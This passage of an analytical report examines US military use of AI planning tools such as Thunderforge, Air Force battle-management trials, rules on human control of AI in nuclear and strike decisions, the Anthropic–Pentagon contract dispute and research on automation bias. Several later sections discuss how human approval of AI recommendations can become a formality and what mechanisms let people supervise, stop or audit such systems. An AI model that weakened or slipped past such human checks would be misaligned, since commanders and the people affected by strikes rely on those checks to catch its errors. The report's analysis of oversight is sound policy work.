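The staff then recommends an option and the commander chooses. Scale AI has promised that its tools will be "always under human oversight", and Admiral Samuel Paparo, the head of INDOPACOM, said the AI his headquarters already used was "not a replacement for human decisions". Neither statement specifies which steps a person must approve. Most of the Thunderforge functions DIU has described provide information or recommendations, but DIU also lists "automated workflows" and has not made clear whether these only move drafts between offices or could also send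 out instructions.

### Use at the two commands

INDOPACOM planned to use Thunderforge in the second half of its 2025 Pacific Sentry exercise, in which headquarters staff face a simulated enemy. Bob Stephenson, the command's director of requirements and resources, told a reporter that the staff had already used online AI tools for the first time in one exercise. The next phase would combine the reasoning models then available with Thunderforge's agents, simulations and assessment of courses of action (Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025)). He spoke before that phase began, so his account contains no results.

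The most recent public figure comes from marketing material, a Scale AI eBook. *Media Monitor* (2026), carried by the aggregator Newsroom America in October 2026, summarizes a Breaking Defense item about the eBook. It describes Thunderforge as in use at both commands and mentions independent testing by an unnamed "leading defense research organization". Planning teams reportedly finished mission analysis 36% faster than control groups, with work of equal or higher quality. Using control groups is encouraging, but without the study outsiders cannot check how many teams took part, who judged the quality, or whether the tool tested was Thunderforge.

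Scale AI's marketing also extended the figure from mission analysis to planning as a whole. *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page for the eBook, advertises a 36% cut in "strategic and operational planning time". Mission analysis is only one of several stages of planning. If it takes a quarter of the total time and the other stages stay the same, a 36% saving there shortens the whole process by 9%. The other stages may also become faster, since agents can reportedly build a simulation scenario in hours rather than the weeks specialists need, but that claim is separate from the 36% figure.

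DIU said in 2025 that it would extend Thunderforge to the other combatant commands if it met expectations. No announcement of an extension had been found by early December 2026. Thunderforge is also no longer the only such project. Special Operations Command has given Smack Technologies a deal for a different prototype for joint campaigning (DefenseScoop, *Smack Technologies lands new deal for AI prototype*, 2026).

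### How machine-made plans have done in tests

The Air Force has published more numbers than DIU has. Since 2025 it has run a series of trials in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each, software teams have about two weeks to build tools for battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. Most of the problems these tools address take minutes to solve, so the results are only indirect evidence about software that plans a campaign.

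| Trial | Task | People without the tools | With AI tools | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | One battle-management decision | Baseline | About 7 times faster | No more mistakes than people |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds | Error rate similar to people's |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Generate courses of action | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute | People 48% valid, best tool 97% |
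| MASH, May 2026 | Three linked decisions | 1 tasking in 50 to 60 minutes | 5 or 6 in the same time | No figure published |

In DASH 1, battle managers worked through a scenario with their existing tools and then a similar one with the AI prototypes, according to Executive Gov. That order favours the software, because people tend to solve a type of problem faster the second time. A fairer design would have half the crews start with the AI.

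DASH 2 asked six companies and one military team for software that could rank the weapons available against a target. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). That is about 300 per problem. One company's recommendations were valid about 70% of the time, and a single correction would have raised that above 90%. At 70%, a list of 300 would contain about 90 invalid options. Nobody would read the whole list, so the validity rate of the top-ranked options is more useful, but the Air Force has not published it.

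Officials also measured speed in different ways. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* reports that Colonel John Ohlund, who led the trials, said the machines were sixteen times faster. Major General Robert Claude's figures, in the table, imply that they were 120 times faster for a set of options, or 400 times faster per option. Part of the gap may come from whether the measurement includes the time an operator spends reading the machine's output.

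Claude was also more cautious about quality. He told reporters that the machines' plans "weren't necessarily completely viable" and that a human would have to check them for the foreseeable future (Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025)). He gave the example of software that picks an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud (The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*). An error like that is easy to miss in a plan that otherwise looks competent. Checking also takes time. If an officer spends two minutes on each of ten options that the software produced in eight seconds, the whole process takes about twenty minutes, longer than the people took to write three options.

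In DASH 3, battle managers from the United States, Canada and Britain had to build whole courses of action, such as moving aircraft from a damaged base. Fewer than half of their options were "viable and tactically valid", while the best tool reached 97%, according to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the official account published by the U.S. Air Force in January 2026. The account compares typical human performance with the best of several tools, but omits the other tools' scores and the number of plans judged. It also does not explain how the judges decided what was valid.

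Ohlund told Breaking Defense why the people did badly (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, 2026). The organisers had deliberately put them under stress and given them problems outside their normal training, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship. They worked with unclassified stand-ins for the systems they knew, after reading about 20 pages of new material. The software had the same briefing, but the company behind the best tool had first cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its program could use. The reported time of under a minute evidently excludes that preparation.

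The result still matters because real crises also bring unfamiliar problems and too much to read, and a tool that stores every missile's range would help. Ohlund's team reported no hallucinations (invented or irrelevant output). But Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so people added airfield closures and delays by hand.

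In May 2026 the Air Force linked three functions in a larger trial, the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (MASH). One tool recommended options for dealing with a target, another ranked the means of carrying them out, and a third added the support that the top choices needed, such as refuelling (Henley, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). A single captain said his crew completed five or six taskings in the time that one had taken a week earlier, but the crew had also gained a week of practice. Ohlund said that analysis of the data was still under way (DefenseScoop, *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*).

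Testing tools separately cannot show how their errors affect one another when the tools are linked. If each of three tools is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three are right only about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). A later tool might correct an earlier one's mistake or produce a polished plan based on it. The trial could measure which happens more often, but the Air Force has not yet released validity figures.

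Another DASH trial followed in July 2026. The U.S. Air Force's official account, Henley's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*, reports that the tools recommended actions against targets and generated courses of action, and that the scenarios included rules of engagement that changed during the fight. It gives no figures for speed or validity. Ohlund said that future trials would use ambiguous problems with "no perfect answer". Those will be harder to score because judges can agree that an infrared seeker will fail in cloud, but may well disagree about whether to risk a convoy this week or wait for more escorts. Much of a combatant commander's work consists of choices like that.

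Campaign software also depends on how well its simulations represent war. In November 2026 Eliahu Niewood, who directs the Department of the Air Force's studies and analysis, said that the fog of war, even on the US side, was "not something we really know how to incorporate" in wargames. He suggested that AI versions of commanders and operators might help (Losey 2026, *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*). If Thunderforge's simulations have the same gap, a convoy plan could succeed in every run without being tested against false reports or late orders.

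## The limits officials state on AI in command, and what makes them binding

Officials in the Biden and Trump administrations have promised that AI will not take over a commander's decisions. Such a promise binds later commanders only if a rule backs it, and the rules differ for nuclear weapons, ordinary strikes and planning.

### Nuclear weapons

In October 2024, General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, which runs US nuclear forces, told an intelligence conference that AI could speed up nuclear decision-making but must never make the decisions. Two executive policies supported his position. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The framework issued with National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), also in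 October 2024, prohibited federal agencies from removing the human from the loop for those actions.

NSPM-11 rescinded NSM-25 and its guidance in June 2026, and the White House text does not mention nuclear weapons. The prohibition seems to have been removed as part of a wholesale replacement. Nothing public suggests that the administration wants a machine to order a launch.

The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 declares it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action. This statute remains in force until Congress changes it, but the declaration carries no penalty. It is also less clear about software that informs the president. If such software misidentified harmless satellite signals as an attack, people would still make and carry out the decision, but on false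 information. The 2022 and 2024 policies covered that case with the word "informing".

### The decision to strike

Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks said in 2023 that a human is always responsible for the use of force. She based this on Directive 3000.09, whose 2023 text is still the latest published version. Her statement matches the directive fairly well, because the directive does not require a person to approve each target, and a person can be responsible for a weapon without doing so.

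In March 2026, during the Iran campaign, Admiral Brad Cooper promised that humans would always decide what to shoot. His promise went further than the directive, so it depends only on his command's practice. He added that AI tools had cut some work from hours or days to seconds. In June, an unnamed defence official told NOTUS that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions", but did not define "critical".

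Secretary Pete Hegseth has mostly described the limit as a legal one. In a speech in January 2026, he said the department's AI would work within the laws that govern it and he would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". The law of war constrains every strike, whatever software helped prepare it, but it sets no minimum for how much of the reasoning a person must do.

### Planning

Admiral Samuel Paparo's remark that his command's AI was "not a replacement for human decisions" has the least support in policy. The main written standard that applies is the department's five AI Ethical Principles. The 2020 memorandum that adopted them covered both combat and non-combat functions, so they apply to planning software that the directive excludes. But a staff could follow all five principles and still send the commander a plan that no officer had examined closely.

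Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January 2026 recast "responsible AI", rejecting what it called utopian idealism and barring models with ideological "tuning". It did not expressly cancel the principles. The 2023 directive also includes them for weapons, but for planning tools they depend on the older memorandum, which a secretary can replace by signing a new one.

NSM-25 had added a second layer of requirements. *National Security Memorandum on AI*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, describes it as establishing governance frameworks for responsible use. Under its framework, agencies had to test high-impact AI, train its operators and keep clear human accountability. NSPM-11 ordered a replacement policy by 3 September 2026, to be as consistent as appropriate with the rules for civilian agencies. It also ordered a classified annex, which may contain limits that outsiders cannot see.

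### "Any lawful use" and the dispute with Anthropic

Until 2026, some limits on military AI came from the companies that sold it. Hegseth's January memorandum directed the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, so that vendors could not forbid lawful uses. According to the Arms Control Association, the order implied that the department would also reassess its own earlier restraints.

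Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what followed, drawing on the court's opinion. On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him until 27 February to accept an "all lawful uses" term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude presented a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days.

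Amodei argued that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance that AI makes possible. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, answered that existing law and policy dealt with both concerns and that the public had to trust its military. He said the department had offered to acknowledge those rules in writing. Anthropic replied that the proposed wording would have let the department set the safeguards aside.

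Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the appeals court in Washington that the Defense Department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from doing work the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic had denied that it could alter or shut down Claude inside the department's systems during an operation.

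In the summer of 2026 a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing Anthropic for its criticism, but on 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one under a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the exclusion stands in the meantime. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Morse, writing on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed three major rulings for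 the executive since 2018.

An Anthropic victory would do little to limit the use of AI in headquarters, because neither of the company's prohibitions covered decision support. Central Command used Claude through Maven during the Iran campaign.

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department at the end of February. According to the company's published account, its models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, or take over other high-stakes decisions that require human approval under the same rules. The contract therefore restricts AI in command only where another rule already does. No published rule requires a person to approve the steps of a plan, so the clause may restrict little in planning.

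### What NSPM-11 asks of vendors and commanders

NSPM-11 turned the department's position in that dispute into presidential policy. Agencies must ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can block the use of an AI system that forces depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, an agency must end its contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies. The agency's head may grant exceptions lasting up to a year but must report each exception to two of the president's assistants.

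This helps a staff in practice, because a vendor cannot quietly swap the model behind a planning tool whose weaknesses officers have learned. The memorandum leaves unclear what happens to safeguards built into the model. If a model has been trained to refuse certain requests, one could argue that the vendor has prevented a use, or that the government knowingly bought a product with limits.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the memorandum as preserving clear lines of accountability, but the memorandum's text is narrower. It makes commanders and agency heads responsible for ensuring that "these obligations" are met, and the obligations in that paragraph concern free speech, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and civil liberties. The paragraph does not mention strikes or war plans, for which commanders remain answerable under military law and the law of war. Even on civil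 liberties, EPIC, a privacy group, says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to rights while speeding up deployment.

Two less noticed orders may matter more to a planning staff. Officials had until 3 October to create a curriculum that teaches personnel what current AI can and cannot do, and to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. Both orders could apply to planning software as well as to weapons.

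### The Senate committee's bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would write several of these limits into law. It keeps the directive's phrase on human judgment and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* that some of the text comes from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona meant to keep human authority over lethal force.

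The bill does not define human judgment, but it does specify what people need in order to exercise it. According to the Arms Control Association, systems would have to:

- let human operators supervise them, and intervene or stop them;
- have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control;
- give controllers adequate monitoring data;
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection;
- comply with international law, the rules of engagement and department policy.

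The records would be the largest change for targeting software. After a mistaken strike, investigators could check whether the software proposed the target, which data it used and what the approving officer saw. The bill would also create a repository of failures and near misses, and would give much of the testing to the department's operational test office, whose budget the Pentagon proposed to cut by two-thirds.

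On nuclear weapons, the bill bars AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". This limit is firmer than the 2025 declaration, and a later president could not rescind it. But it covers only the decision, not the information behind it, and the bill omits a ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed on 2 June.

Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision of the directive, told NOTUS that Congress "could make a difference" by enshrining the human role in decisions to use force. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* likewise calls for robust limits in the final act. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, warned that a policy on this technology can be outdated within six months. That risk is a reason for Congress to legislate on records and the power to intervene,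 where rules will still make sense when the models change, and to leave technical standards to the department.

The bill has not become law. A Senate vote to begin debate failed 50 to 46 on 14 July (MeriTalk) because Democrats objected to the administration's handling of the war with Iran (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*). The House passed its own version 216 to 212 on 22 July (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*). The House committee's text mostly told the Pentagon to address similar issues when it updates the directive. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) could still compare the House version only with the Senate committee's version. As of early December, there was no sign that the Senate had passed the bill.

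The Senate does not have to pass its own version first. In several recent years, committee leaders negotiated a common text that both chambers then approved. Negotiators could keep the AI provisions, narrow them towards the House wording or drop them. If Congress passes nothing before its term ends in early January 2027, the bill lapses.

### Whether approval amounts to control

All these limits assume that a person who approves a recommendation controls it. Witnesses challenged that assumption before Congress on 16 September 2026. They argued that human approval may not be enough as AI does more to identify and recommend targets and leaves less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

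The argument has three premises: a person needs time and some grounds for refusing in order to judge a recommendation, AI increases the number and speed of recommendations, and the number of reviewers does not rise to match. If all three hold, each recommendation gets less scrutiny, and at some point approval becomes a formality.

NOTUS reported that Claude helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign. A single cell approving them all in that time would have had 86 seconds for each on average, and ten cells working in parallel would have had about 14 minutes. But staffs prepare many targets for the opening of a war weeks or months ahead, so the rate of attack does not show how long anyone spent checking them. The third premise is also uncertain. The Army corps did with 20 people what had once taken 2,000, but the comparison does not show how many of the 2,000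 were reviewing targets and how many were searching for them.

Critics often cite the mistaken strike on the Iranian girls' school in Minab as an example of the danger. Nobody has publicly established whether AI proposed the school as a target, ranked it or played any part in checking it. If an outdated label caused the strike, the case is more about whether officers have grounds to refuse a strike than about how quickly they must decide. An officer with an extra hour would still have approved the strike if every screen drew on the same old record. A recent photograph or an independently kept list of schools would have helped more than extra time.

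In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task, some with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

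Professionals make the same error. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The suggestions for 12 of the mammograms were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
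| High | 82% | 46% |

If software recommended 1,000 targets and a hypothetical 2% were wrong, reviewers who matched the most experienced radiologists would catch about 9 of the 20 errors, and reviewers who matched the least experienced would catch 4. Targeting officers may do better because they work in teams, with lawyers and several sources of intelligence, but they may also do worse under fire. The figures still make it hard to assume that a human check removes most of a machine's errors.

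One argument for the technology is NSPM-11's claim that AI can "enable precise operations that minimize harm to civilians". If software errs less often than a tired staff, fewer civilians may die even when human review is weak. This could well be true, but the department has not published the error rates that would show it. Precision also does not help when the wrong building is on the target list, because an accurate missile will still hit it.

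The second reply is that officers have more time to think when software sorts data in seconds, and Cooper presented the Iran tools in roughly those terms. The benefit depends on what a commander does with the saved time. A staff that used to spend six hours finding ten targets and one hour checking them could now spend most of the day checking. It could also look for sixty targets and still spend only one hour checking them, and war creates strong pressure to do that.

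The third is accountability. The defence official quoted by NOTUS placed responsibility for any AI tool's lawful use with the human operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". In a follow-up experiment, *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer automation-bias errors when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance, but answering for their speed did not have the same effect. A command that praises its staff for targets processed per day may therefore lose the benefit, even if everyone knows who is legally responsible.

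Training probably helps too, if it goes far enough. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones, with advice from a human or an AI. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it, those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew more. A short introductory course could leave officers in the group that relies on AI too much.

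The objection is therefore right that approval can be a formality under some conditions, but it does not show that it always is. An officer with enough time, a second source of data and a commander who accepts refusals can exercise real control over a recommendation. The department could find out how much control its staffs have by planting errors in exercises and counting how many the approving officers catch. No such count is public for Maven or Thunderforge.
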